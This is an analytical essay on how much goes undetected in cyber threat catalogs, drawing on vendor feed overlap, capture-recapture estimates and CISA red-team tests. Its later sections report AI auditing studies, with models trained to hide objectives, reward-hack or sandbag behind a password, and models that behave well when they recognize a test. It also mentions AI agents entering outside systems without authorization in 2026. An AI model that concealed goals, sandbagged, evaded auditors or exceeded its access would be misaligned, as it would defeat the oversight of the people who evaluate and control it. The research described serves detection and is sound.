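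Volt Typhoon's victims included communications, energy, transportation and water organizations. CISA and its partners concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, rather than gathering intelligence in the usual way. That purpose makes an intruder unusually hard to detect. A spy has to keep copying documents, and each theft is another chance to get caught. Once Volt Typhoon had working passwords, it did very little besides study the network and renew its access. At one victim, it probably copied the database of account passwords from three servers over four years.

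The group rarely used malware once it was inside a network. It logged in with real accounts, ran tools already on the computers, and in some cases may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours. It also deleted selected log entries. Defenders searching for malicious files would have found few or none, and the log entries they needed might have been missing.

Governments first described Volt Typhoon publicly in May 2023. If the group was already inside some networks by early 2019, as the advisory implies, it had been there for about four years before defenders could read about it. Catalogs already covered its techniques, including the use of stolen passwords and the misuse of built-in tools, but not the group itself or its purpose. A water company that used these catalogs to decide which adversaries to prepare for would have had little reason to expect a foreign state to wait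 inside its network for years.

The advisory's figure of "at least five years" is a minimum for only some victims, not an average for Volt Typhoon or for state-backed groups in general. Some of the victims were small organizations with limited security, where any intruder might have stayed a long time.

### Searching old data for zero-day attacks

Stored data can sometimes reveal attacks that nobody noticed when they happened. Bilge and Dumitras used such data to study zero-days in *Before We Knew It* (2012). They point out that data on these attacks usually become available only after someone discovers them. But Symantec, where both worked, had kept records of the files on 11 million customers' computers. Once a flaw became public and analysts knew which files exploited it, Bilge and Dumitras could search the records for earlier appearances of those files.

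Researchers found 18 zero-day attacks between 2008 and 2011. According to The Register (2012), 11 of the 18 were previously undetected, even though they had left traces on customers' computers. eWeek reported that the attacks began between 19 days and 30 months before the flaws became public, with an average of 312 days.

This average measures the time until a flaw became public, not the time until a victim found an intruder. Right truncation probably makes it too low. RAND accounted for this problem in its much longer estimate of 6.9 years for a private stockpile. The number of attacks is also a minimum, because the data came from customers who had agreed to share it and were running Symantec's software, which a careful attacker might have avoided, as fast16 did.

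After a flaw became public, the number of attacks exploiting it rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Most recorded attacks on such a flaw will therefore date from after disclosure, when many attackers can use it and defenders know what to look for. The few attackers who had it first will account for a tiny fraction of the recorded attacks, even if they chose the most valuable targets.

Bilge and Dumitras could find these early attacks only because Symantec had kept its data for years. With 90 days of records, they could not have traced an attack back to its start 312 days before disclosure.

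## Comparisons between catalogs: overlap, omissions and commercial motives

Bilge and Dumitras could search only the computers of Symantec's customers, and every other company's data is similarly partial. But when two companies track the same attackers, each company's records show some of what the other missed. If the records hardly overlap, at least one company is missing a lot.

### Two paid feeds on the same 22 groups

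The most expensive threat intelligence is hard to study because vendors forbid their customers to share it with researchers. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) gained access for *A different cup of TI?* because one of them was an intern at an organization that subscribed to two market leaders, whose names they had to withhold. Such vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year.

The data covered 2013 to 2018 and included 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators. Both vendors claimed to track 22 of the same groups, but they seldom recorded the same indicators for those groups. On average per group, 2.8 percent of the network addresses, 4.0 percent of the domains and 2.5 percent of the file hashes appeared in both vendors' data. The highest overlap was 21 percent, for the network addresses of one group.

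The two vendors had 44 indicators in common across everything they supplied on the same topics during the last five months of 2018. These made up 13.0 percent of the smaller feed and 1.3 percent of the larger one. The slower vendor was on average more than a month behind. That average is based on only 44 cases and leaves out every indicator that one of the vendors never found.

Both vendors may have changed a lot since 2018, but researchers still use these figures. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) quotes a similar ceiling of 4.5 percent from earlier work. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, August 2026) cites the original 2.5 to 4.0 percent. Other recent studies have measured public catalogs and the sharing between vendors, which are easier to observe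 than the contents of paid feeds.

### Estimating what both vendors missed

Capture-recapture, the method for estimating what two catalogs both missed, comes from counting animals. Suppose ecologists catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. A week later they catch 80 fish and find marks on 20. A quarter of the second catch is marked, so the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of all the fish, and the lake has about 400. If one sample contains n₁ animals, another contains n₂, and m animals appear in both, the estimated total is

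N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

The same formula works for catalogs. The two feeds shared 44 indicators, which were 13.0 percent of the smaller feed and 1.3 percent of the larger one, so the feeds had about 340 and 3,400 indicators. The formula gives a total of about 26,000.

The larger feed contained 13 percent of the smaller one, so if the smaller feed is a fair sample of everything the feeds could list, the larger feed has 13 percent of the total. By the same reasoning, the smaller feed has 1.3 percent. Together they would have about 14 percent, and both vendors would have missed the other 86 percent.

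With 44 matches, chance would typically put the estimated total off by only about 15 percent. The formula's assumptions are a much larger source of error. It assumes that an item's inclusion in one catalog doesn't affect its chance of inclusion in the other, that at least one catalog is equally likely to include every item, and that analysts recognize every match.

### Why the total does not count attackers

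The 26,000 items are indicators, and one attacker can leave hundreds of them. A group can register new domains cheaply, and any change to a program gives it a new hash. Suppose a group uses 200 domains and each of two vendors finds 20 of them at random. We would expect the vendors to have two domains in common, about 5 percent of the 38 they found between them. This is close to the overlap Bouwman and colleagues measured, even though both vendors in this example know about the attacker.

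The low overlap is therefore a problem for a company that hopes to block attackers with a list of domains. It is much weaker evidence of how many groups are missing from the catalogs, especially since the researchers chose 22 groups that both vendors already knew.

Dependence between feeds biases totals estimated from their overlap. Vendors specialize in different regions and industries, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. They also copy from one another, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

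Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, tracked this copying directly. They wrote harmless programs that behaved suspiciously and submitted them to 30 security vendors. Each time someone ran a program, it contacted a unique domain whose name encoded where it had run before. It also dropped a modified copy of itself, so the researchers could follow a file from one company to the next. Of the vendors, 67 percent ran the files in a sandbox, an isolated computer for testing suspicious programs, but only 17 percent shared what they extracted. Four vendors did much of the enriching and redistributing.

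Two feeds that both buy from one of those four would often agree, even if neither had found anything independently. But most vendors did not share their findings, which fits the small overlap between the two paid feeds. An analyst who sees only the feeds cannot easily tell whether shared sources or unshared findings affect the overlap more.

The table applies the formula to four invented cases, each with a true total of 1,000 attacks. In the second row, the attacks are split evenly between two regions, and each catalog gets 90 of its 100 records from its home region. In the third, one catalog copies half of its records from the other. The fourth uses the earlier example of 900 ordinary attacks and 100 capable ones, and each catalog has a 50 percent chance of detecting an ordinary attack and a 2 percent chance of detecting a capable one.

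| Situation | Records in each catalog | Expected matches | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent catalogs, equally detectable attacks | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Catalogs that specialize by region | 100 | 3.6 | about 2,800 |
| One catalog copies half its records | 100 | 55 | about 180 |
| Capable attackers who are hard to detect | 452 | 225 | about 908 |

The estimate in the last row, 908, is within 10 percent of the true total, but 900 of the attacks were ordinary, so it accounts for only 8 of the 100 capable ones. Capable attacks add very little to either catalog, and they are so unlikely to appear in both that they add almost nothing to the matches.

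If the capable attackers had no chance of detection, each catalog would have 450 records, 225 of them shared. The formula would give 900 whether capable attackers had carried out 100 more intrusions or 100,000 more. Capture-recapture therefore still has the problem that a catalog shows only the product of an attack's frequency and its detection probability, although it can estimate how many attacks similar to the recorded ones are missing.

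An analyst could try to estimate the number of capable attackers separately. Each catalog would have about two records of them, and the expected number of matches would be 0.04, so there would usually be no matches and the formula would require dividing by zero. With three or more catalogs, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them, but adding catalogs doesn't help with attackers that none of them can detect. A list made in a completely different way, such as the NSA's Territorial Dispute signatures, is more useful than another feed from customers' computers.

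### How complete are the public catalogs?

*From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) compared ATT&CK with Malpedia, a public catalog of attackers and malware. Malpedia listed 800 groups to ATT&CK's 152 and linked to about 17 times as many reports.

Malpedia contains 145 of the 152 groups in ATT&CK. The overlap has been described as small because these shared groups make up only about 18 percent of all the groups in the two catalogs combined. But Malpedia has more than five times as many groups as ATT&CK, so this figure could not exceed 19 percent even if Malpedia contained every group in ATT&CK.

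Applying capture-recapture to these data, alongside the two paid feeds, gives very different impressions of how much is missing.

| Items compared | Smaller catalog | Larger catalog | Shared | Estimated total | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in ATT&CK and Malpedia | 152 | 800 | 145 | 839 | 96% |
| Software in ATT&CK and Malpedia | 794 | 3,367 | 498 | 5,368 | 68% |
| Report links in ATT&CK and Malpedia | 930 | 15,699 | 522 | 27,970 | 58% |
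| Indicators in two paid feeds | about 340 | about 3,400 | 44 | about 26,000 | 14% |

The 96 percent in the first row suggests, at most, that few groups with a published name are missing from both catalogs. It does not mean that defenders know almost every group, because both catalogs collect published reports, often from the same publishers. Of the 218 websites whose reports ATT&CK cites, 194 also appear in Malpedia. A group that no vendor has written about is therefore likely to be missing from both, and its absence does not affect the estimate.

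Estimating the total number of groups from the overlap between two catalogs depends on matching the names correctly. If an analyst misses half of the true matches, the estimated total doubles. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025) collected 3,287 names for attackers from 17 vendors' naming systems and other sources. Bouwman and colleagues could link only about 30 percent of the paid indicators to a common list of groups, so they measured overlap on the better-documented part of the data.

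Comparing catalogs reveals more about omissions inside a group's profile. Saha and colleagues downloaded 920 reports that ATT&CK cites and searched them for ATT&CK's technique ID numbers. Only 122 reports used these numbers, but together they mentioned 470 different techniques. ATT&CK linked only 451 techniques to any group, even though it drew on all of its reports. Its editors had apparently left out techniques that the reports listed by number. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since a report can mention a technique that the group did not use.

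Reports in Malpedia mentioned another 248 techniques that ATT&CK had not linked to any group. These omissions can make ordinary behavior look distinctive. In ATT&CK, APT28 was the only group linked to network denial of service, in which attackers flood a network with traffic. This attack is common, and Saha and colleagues suspect that other groups use it too. A defender who took ATT&CK's group profiles literally might blame APT28 for someone else's attack.

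Cyentia found that incident responders and companies that manage security for others reported two to three times as many different techniques as sources that relied only on sensor data or public information. An investigator who examines a whole intrusion can follow the attacker from one computer to the next, while a sensor may record only the step that triggered an alert. A group known mainly from sensor data may therefore seem to use fewer techniques than one that incident responders have investigated.

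The way researchers choose their cases can also make coverage look better. Emeksiz and colleagues found that two types of public source covered 92.6 percent of 54 attacks on critical infrastructure between 2010 and 2024. This can help a power company decide which alerts to read first. But the study included only attacks that had a confirmed effect on operations and at least one relevant public signal on or before the day of the attack, so attacks that every source had missed could not lower the measured coverage. The criteria would also exclude an intruder like Volt Typhoon, which waits inside a network without disrupting anything.

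The study also used 12 comparison cases in which a security flaw or warning had led to no publicly reported harm within 180 days. Emeksiz and colleagues acknowledge that these could include undetected attacks, but argue that this would make the difference between attacks and comparison cases look smaller than it is. That is plausible for their main test, but a power company could not use it to work out how many intrusions the company would still miss after reading both sources.

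### Attacks on people who cannot pay

A vendor may detect an attack and still have little reason to report it publicly. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, argue that public reports are mainly advertisements for a company's private reports and protection services. They identify three features that make an operation worth reporting: an unusual method, a prominent victim and a prominent attacker. Attacks on activists, journalists and charities often lack an unusual method and a prominent victim. These victims tend to have weak defenses, so simple methods work against them, and they can't afford expensive security products.

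One study covered 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, of which 629 came from companies and 71 from independent research centers such as the Citizen Lab. Only 82 of the company reports (13 percent) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 (4 percent) made it their main subject. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although the Citizen Lab had detected servers for such spyware in 51 countries by 2018.

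These percentages alone are weak evidence of neglect because nobody knows what share of all attacks targets civil society. The 13 percent figure could be too low or about right. The researchers therefore examined three operations that the Citizen Lab had investigated.

In the Tainted Leaks operation, attackers stole a journalist's emails, inserted false information and published them. The evidence pointed to APT28. Civil society made up 21 percent of the targets in the wider campaign, just behind governments at 24 percent. A company's study of another APT28 campaign found that 36 percent of the targets were civil society. Yet only 15 of 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and only 2 gave it priority. Someone who learned about APT28 from these reports would think of it as a threat to governments and large companies.

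The Citizen Lab's Spying on a Budget describes a much cruder operation against Tibetan activists, which it estimates cost about $1,000. No company had reported on the attacker before the Citizen Lab did. Six months later, the security company Recorded Future attributed a more sophisticated campaign to the same attacker. This fits the theory that companies prefer to report on unusual methods, but a more active campaign may also have been easier to notice.

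The Familiar Feeling operation is the most useful of the three because it helps to separate what companies saw from what they chose to discuss. It targeted Tibetan activists too, and the Citizen Lab linked it to a group called Tropic Trooper. Five company reports covered the group, and none mentioned civil society, although one cited Citizen Lab research that did. Another listed a domain with "tibetnews" in its name among its indicators but did not discuss what the name implied about the targets. At least some of the evidence had reached the companies, but they left it out of their accounts of whom the group attacked.

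One reason for caution is that all three cases came from the Citizen Lab, which Deibert directs and whose researchers look for attacks on civil society. Maschmeyer and colleagues accept that independent centers have a bias of their own, and they describe the cases as a test of whether the theory is plausible. Another reason is that Bouwman and colleagues found that civil society was the third most common target in the two paid vendors' reports, after government and finance. The two studies may not conflict, since a sector can rank third with a fairly small share of the reports, but these vendors did write about attacks on civil society for their paying customers.

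This kind of selection hides crude attackers with poor victims, whereas the earlier filters mostly hide skilled ones, and the same catalog can be missing both. Rahman and colleagues concluded from published reports that the average APT attack is not very sophisticated. The true average may be even lower if companies leave out the simplest attacks, or higher if the best attackers escape detection. The reports don't show which omission is larger.

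Customers put little pressure on vendors to fill these gaps. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid threat intelligence and found that limited coverage was not one of their main concerns. They wanted small, carefully selected feeds that did not waste their analysts' time. This preference is sensible for a team that already has more alerts than it can investigate, but it rewards vendors more for reducing false alarms, which customers notice, than for finding additional attackers, which customers can't tell are missing.

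### Which governments appear as attackers

Companies may also avoid embarrassing their own governments. In *The rise of responsible behavior*, Yoffe, Matania and Sommer (2025) found that Western companies' reports on Western attackers fell in both number and depth between 2010 and 2022. They attribute the decline to a shift from mainly commercial reasons for publishing to a growing concern with geopolitics and national security.

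Reports would also decline if Western agencies carried out fewer operations or hid them better. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what the companies found and decided not to publish. The reluctance also has exceptions. The American company Symantec reported on Stuxnet 0.5, Longhorn and fast16, though it did not name the agency behind Longhorn.

Maschmeyer and colleagues found a similar pattern in attacks on civil society. Company reports attributed 40 campaigns to states, 35 of them to China, Russia or Iran. Independent centers attributed 6 campaigns to those three countries and 11 to others, including Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. The numbers are small, and the centers may have looked harder at governments that buy spyware. Still, a Mexican journalist who relied on company reports would not learn of the most likely attacker.

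These habits affect comparisons between countries. *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 1,509 public reports from 2014 to 2023. It counts 62 Chinese campaigns against the United States and concludes that China attacked the United States 31 times more often than the United States attacked China. That ratio implies only 2 recorded American campaigns against China.

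The 31 to 1 ratio covers only published campaigns. If American operations against China were a tenth as likely to reach these archives as Chinese operations against the United States, because they were harder to detect or fewer companies wanted to publish them, the true ratio would be about 3 to 1. China may well carry out many more such attacks, but the archives do not show how many more.

### A few famous groups and the apparent decline of zero-days

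Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues combined three archives of reports and removed 1,003 duplicates. They used a language model to extract details such as the attacker and the victim's country, and checked its output by hand on about 120 reports. They identified 446 attackers. The ten most active accounted for 326 campaigns, or 21.6 percent of the total. Lazarus, a North Korean group, had the most with 76, followed by APT28 with 64.

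These groups are active, but their fame probably adds to their totals. After several reports on APT28, analysts know its servers, code and habits, so they can recognize its next campaign more easily than one by a group nobody has described. Companies also have more reason to publish reports on APT28 because readers have heard of it. A new group with as many campaigns might appear in the archives as a handful of unattributed incidents. The researchers found a named attacker in only 72 percent of the reports.

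Their figures on zero-days are harder to interpret. Attackers used a zero-day in 204 of the campaigns, or 13.5 percent. Reported use peaked between 2014 and 2016 and then fell. Among the ten countries that attackers targeted most, the count dropped from 50 cases in 2015 to 9 in 2019. The archives contain 135 reports for 2015 and 201 for 2019, so a shortage of reports cannot explain the drop. For 2023 they contain only 74, and the researchers warn that recent years are less complete.

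The researchers suggest that attackers had less need for zero-days because many victims had not patched known flaws, or that zero-days had become too expensive. Both explanations are reasonable, but investigators may also have become less able to identify zero-days. A malicious document leaves a file that analysts can study, while an attack on a firewall may leave only short-lived logs, as with BRICKSTORM. Reports that did not establish how attackers got in would make zero-days look rarer than they were.

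Google's counts moved in the opposite direction. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, keeps a list of zero-days that attackers have been caught using. It counted 28 for 2015, 25 for 2020 and 58 for 2021. The team attributed the 2021 jump mainly to better detection and disclosure, not just to attackers using more zero-days. For example, Apple and Google's Android team had recently started saying in their security notices when attackers were already exploiting a flaw, so the count now included flaws whose fixes would previously have looked routine.

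Google counts zero-day flaws regardless of who exploited them, while Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues count published APT campaigns. A flaw that a spyware company uses against a few journalists' phones adds one to Google's total but may never appear in a security vendor's report, because those reports rarely covered spyware. Zero-day use could therefore have fallen among the groups that vendors prefer to write about while rising elsewhere.

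Alternatively, overall use may have hardly changed. If attackers had used 250 zero-days each year in 2020 and 2021, and defenders had caught and disclosed 10 percent of them in the first year and 23 percent in the second, Google would have reported the same counts it did.

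## Controlled tests: measuring detection when the truth is known

Google's count of zero-days can rise because attackers use more of them or because defenders catch more. Staged attacks can separate these two causes because the testers know how many attacks took place. These tests measure only the early filters, up to the point where someone notices the attack. Researchers can test audits of AI models similarly, by training a fault into a model, giving the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and counting how often the auditors find it.

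### CISA's attacks on real networks

CISA attacks the networks of American organizations, usually at their request, to test how well they detect and respond to intruders. Over three months in 2022, it tested a large critical infrastructure organization with sites across the United States. According to CISA (2023), the red team sent deceptive emails to seven employees and gained access through two of them. It then took over the domain controller, the server that manages a network's accounts and passwords. The team also reached computers next to the organization's most sensitive systems, and as far as it could tell, nobody noticed any of this activity.

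The organization was poor at noticing an attacker who had gotten in, even though it was good at keeping attackers out. It tested its own defenses regularly, and the team found no easy way in through more than three million internet addresses and could not crack any of the 610 service-account passwords it tried.

In 2023, CISA tested a large federal agency without notice in a SILENTSHIELD assessment, which simulates a long intrusion by a foreign state. The team took control of both main parts of the agency's network and moved into another organization's. It then imitated less skilled attackers to draw attention. After five months, CISA told the agency's security staff about the test because they did not appear to be investigating. Since CISA revealed the intrusion itself, five months is only a minimum for how long detection would have taken.

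People at the agency had seen parts of the intrusion. Security software had quarantined several of the team's tools, but staff did not always review its alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange network activity without the security team's knowledge. The forensics team's report on the first break-in did not adequately cover how far the intruders had spread, and analysts who trusted falsified file dates got the timeline wrong. If the intruders had been real, a catalog entry based on that report would have described little beyond how they got in.

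The agency's defenders were used to catching internal red teams that worked in familiar ways. When they found one of CISA's programs, they wrote detection rules for it. The rules detected several similar programs but none from the other six families of tools CISA's team was using to control computers. This is direct evidence that learning to recognize past attackers can cause defenders to miss new ones.

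*Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (CISA, 2024), released that November, describes another test, which lasted about three months at a different critical infrastructure organization. The team got in through a hidden control program that someone had left on a web server during earlier security testing. CISA considered this so dangerous that it notified the organization, and the defenders started to hunt for intruders only after that warning. They cut the team back to four Linux machines but missed its activity on Windows. Because of the warning, we can't know whether they would have found the team unprompted. They had not read an alert about the team's earlier phishing attempt, which suggests they might not have.

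The most informative comparison comes from two tests that CISA ran at the same time and published in August 2026. The methods were nearly identical, according to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). At a water utility, three employees clicked on malicious links, and each click led to an alert. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that staff isolated the three computers after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At a government services organization, security software also raised alerts, but staff did not respond effectively. Paganini's *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (2026) reports that the organization learned of the breach only when CISA told it.

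If both intrusions had been real, the dwell-time statistics would have included the utility's case, at about 20 minutes, but not the government organization's until somebody found that intruder. Until then, an analyst would have concluded from them that this attacker was easy to catch.

The utility responded quickly, but the rest of its network was still vulnerable. To continue the test, its IT staff ran a CISA program on one computer, and the team used that computer to take full control of the network.

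### Which techniques did defenders notice?

At the end of the 2022 test and the one published in 2024, the red team staged 13 events to provoke a reaction. The outcomes show roughly how detection varied by technique.

| Staged event | 2022 test | Test published in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of computers inside the network | No reaction | Not noticed |
| Mapping of accounts and computers | Stopped partway; computer isolated | Noticed; one control domain blocked |
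| Copying out 1 GB of mock data | No reaction | First attempt probably blocked; second succeeded; access cut hours later |
| Unencrypted traffic from a workstation to an outside computer | No reaction | Blocked |
| Locking administrators' accounts | No reaction | Accounts soon reopened; no active response |
| New local administrator accounts (two events) | No reaction | Software removed their privileges; nobody noticed |
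| New domain administrator account | No reaction | Missed because an alert was off; caught on a repeat |
| Moving between computers with an administrator's account (two events) | No reaction | No reaction |
| Unencrypted traffic from a domain controller to an outside computer | No reaction | No reaction |
| Well-known malicious file | Removed by antivirus | Removed by security software |
| Simulated ransomware | Four users reported it | Two of nine users reported it |

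In 2022, the organization reacted to 3 of the 13 events, or 23 percent, though CISA wrote in its summary that the organization detected nothing, even when CISA's team tried to provoke a response. Staff at the other organization seem to have reacted to four events, or 31 percent. Software dealt with another three without anyone noticing, and if those count as detections, the rate is 54 percent. CISA cautions that its team could not see everything this organization did in response.

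Both organizations reacted to the mapping, the well-known file and the ransomware, but neither noticed the red team moving between computers with an administrator's account. A catalog built from what these two networks detected would therefore contain plenty of ransomware and known malware but nothing on moving between computers with stolen accounts, even though the red team did all of these things. This fits Strom and colleagues' warning that a login alone rarely justifies an alert.

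With only two networks, a technique's detection rate must be 0, 50 or 100 percent, so the table is better for identifying which techniques are hard to notice than for measuring how hard they are to notice. The team also wanted the defenders to notice these events, whereas a real spy would try to avoid attention, so the rates are probably too high for capable attackers.

MITRE runs another kind of controlled test, in which it has imitated APTs every year since 2018 against the major vendors' endpoint security products, which monitor individual computers. MITRE publishes the results without interpreting them, so Shen (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, analyzed several years of them for how much the products detected and with what confidence. These tests are useful for comparing products, but they imitate attackers that someone has already documented, so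 a high score is weak evidence that a product would detect an attacker missing from the catalogs. They also leave out the staff who read the alerts, and several of CISA's test attacks succeeded because staff did not act on alerts from the software.

### How far the network results carry

Only one of the five organizations, the water utility, caught CISA's team without help. This suggests a detection rate of 20 percent, but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 72 percent. An analyst who used the 20 percent figure would infer five intrusions for every one that defenders noticed. An analyst who used the ends of the interval would infer as few as 1.4 or as many as 200.

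The five organizations are not a random sample either. CISA publishes these reports in coordination with the organizations it tested, and tests with striking failures make more instructive reports, so the published cases may make defenders look worse than they are. But CISA's wider experience suggests that the failures are common. In *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, CISA writes that its teams often gain access to the system that manages Windows accounts, and that defenders who can monitor it quickly and effectively are rare.

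The testers are also not the most capable attackers. In the SILENTSHIELD test, they got in through a publicly known flaw and a phishing email, and they left the system logs intact so that defenders could investigate afterward. Volt Typhoon deleted selected log entries, and a group with a stockpile like BUSBY's could use flaws unknown to defenders. The five organizations that mostly failed to notice CISA's team would probably do no better against such a group.

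Advance warning makes a test easier for defenders. A few trusted people at each organization know about a requested test, and if word spreads, staff may watch their screens more closely than usual. SILENTSHIELD largely avoids this problem. But a three-month test gives defenders less time than a real intrusion lasting several years, so an organization that missed CISA's team might still have found it eventually.

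### Models with planted faults

In an auditing game, one group trains an AI model to have a hidden fault and another group tries to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the model was given the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its developers did not intend, and was trained to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it. The result is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, and the 95 percent interval runs from 19 to 99 percent. The game also can't be repeated with the same people, because they have learned the answer.

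Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit without remembering the last one. They planted 14 faults, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They put each fault into four versions of the same open model, making 56 models in total. The versions differed in how the model acquired the fault and in how it was trained not to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it could make ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

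The agent found the fault in 35.5 percent of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. This rose to 58.0 percent with the best additional tool, which had a second AI model write varied text for the target to continue.

Detection rates for individual faults varied widely around these averages. Using conversation alone, the agent found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but deference to users who were wrong in only 17. Faults that appeared in many ordinary answers were easier to find than those that depended on a particular situation. For example, some models gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this in conversation. When it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With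 this tool, the agent found the fault in 15 of 16 attempts for one version and 14 of 16 for another.

The agent's success also depended on how the models had been trained. Some had learned their fault from invented documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2 percent on the hardest, where the best tool improved on ordinary conversation by only about two percentage points. An audit team that had practiced only on the easy models would have greatly overestimated its chances on the hard ones.

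More information sometimes made the agent worse. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it summaries from an automated test of the same models, it detected the deference to users far more often, in 41 of 64 attempts, but the concern for animal welfare less often, in 37. It asked the model roughly a third as many questions of its own and spent many of them on suspicions the summaries had raised, much as the federal agency's defenders looked hardest for what someone had already described.

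### False alarms

The agent in AuditBench knew that every model had a fault, whereas a real auditor doesn't know this and has to avoid accusing a sound model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could avoid this mistake by including models that did not sandbag. A model sandbags when it conceals its true capabilities, which could lead evaluators to underestimate how dangerous it is. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic, trained the sandbagging models to perform worse unless the prompt contained a password. They could then supply the password to prove that a model had the ability and was underperforming.

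In the main game, the auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours, they classified only one correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three sound models. The other team had given the sound models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

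An auditor who accused all five models would also have found both sandbaggers, but would have been wrong about the other three. A high detection rate is therefore of little use unless the false-alarm rate is also known. The same is true of networks. In CISA's 2026 test, the government services organization did not respond to the intrusion partly because its staff received too many irrelevant alerts.

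The auditors were better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored every sandbagging model to full performance. But it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues warn against calculating general detection rates from ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team of auditors.

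### Are planted faults easier to find?

A planted fault may differ from one that arises by accident, which could bias the results in either direction. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behavior changes a small part of its internal workings, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that developed gradually. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model locked with a password may reveal its abilities more readily than one that sandbags in pursuit of a goal.

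Direct training can also make a fault harder to find. The sandbagging models did not have to reason about whether to underperform, so auditors had no such reasoning to read. A model that worked out its own plan might reveal it in writing, or it might adapt to the auditors' methods in a way these models could not. Auditing games are therefore better for comparing audit methods than for estimating how many faults go unnoticed in deployed models. But if a method can't find a fault that researchers know is there, a clean result from it is not good evidence that a model has no faults.

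### When a model recognizes the test

Defenders who know that their network is being tested may perform unusually well. An AI model may also recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would elsewhere. A model that did this would resemble fast16, which stayed off computers where certain security products might have recorded it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction r of the situations it believes are real and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes a fraction a of the tests, auditors will see it misbehave at a rate of

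r × (1 − a)

An observed misbehavior rate of 2 percent could come from a model that misbehaves 2 percent of the time and recognizes no tests, or from one that misbehaves 10 percent of the time but recognizes 80 percent of tests and behaves well in them. As with λ and p in a catalog, the observed rate alone can't distinguish these cases.

Auditors therefore need a separate estimate of a, and good ones are hard to get. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, October 2026) used a system called Petri, in which one AI model invents a scenario, a second responds to it and others judge the transcript. The judges also scored evaluation awareness, and most scores were at the bottom of the scale. The scenarios may have been convincing, since the judges generally rated them as realistic, but a model that recognized the test without mentioning it would also score low, because judges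 can score only what appears in the transcript.

The study also shows how much a measured rate can depend on the test. The researchers rated reward hacking on coding tasks from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditing model a real software project to use, the average score for one pair of auditor and target fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When they gave the auditor transcripts of the target's earlier behavior, the average for one pair rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditor only a short summary of the benchmark that the transcripts came from produced most of this kind of increase. Nobody had planted a fault in these models, so there was no ground truth for judging which score was closest to their normal behavior.

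Evaluation awareness is a poor explanation for the fall in reward hacking. If the models had been behaving well because they recognized artificial tests, a more realistic test should have led to more misbehavior. But in the two pairs where the software project clearly reduced reward hacking, the judges rated the scenarios as more realistic. Slater and colleagues had suggested beforehand that a fixed project might limit the auditor's freedom to invent situations that tempt the model. Auditors can therefore miss a behavior because they never created the conditions for it, even if the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested.

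The researchers also tried to study more sophisticated behaviors, such as resisting shutdown, but stopped because these rarely appeared in pilot tests. The models may seldom behave that way, or the pilots may not have provoked it. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by training a model to resist shutdown in some situations and running the same test on it. If the test reliably exposed that model, a low rate in ordinary models would be more convincing evidence that they seldom resist shutdown.

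## Observed AI behavior: how the incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) got into the systems of real organizations without permission. Researchers who run auditing games can check what was found against a known answer, but nobody could do that for these incidents. The public record of them is a new kind of catalog, and an incident has to pass much the same filters as a human intrusion to be included.

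AI developers have an advantage over most victims of hacking because they often keep transcripts of an agent's actions and written reasoning, which they can search for incidents months later.

### Eight cases and their lags

The table lists cases from 2026 in which AI agents acted on outside systems without authorization. Where no detection date has been published, the lag is measured to the date of disclosure, so it is a maximum.

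| Case | Date of event | Date noticed | Who noticed | Date disclosed | Detection lag |
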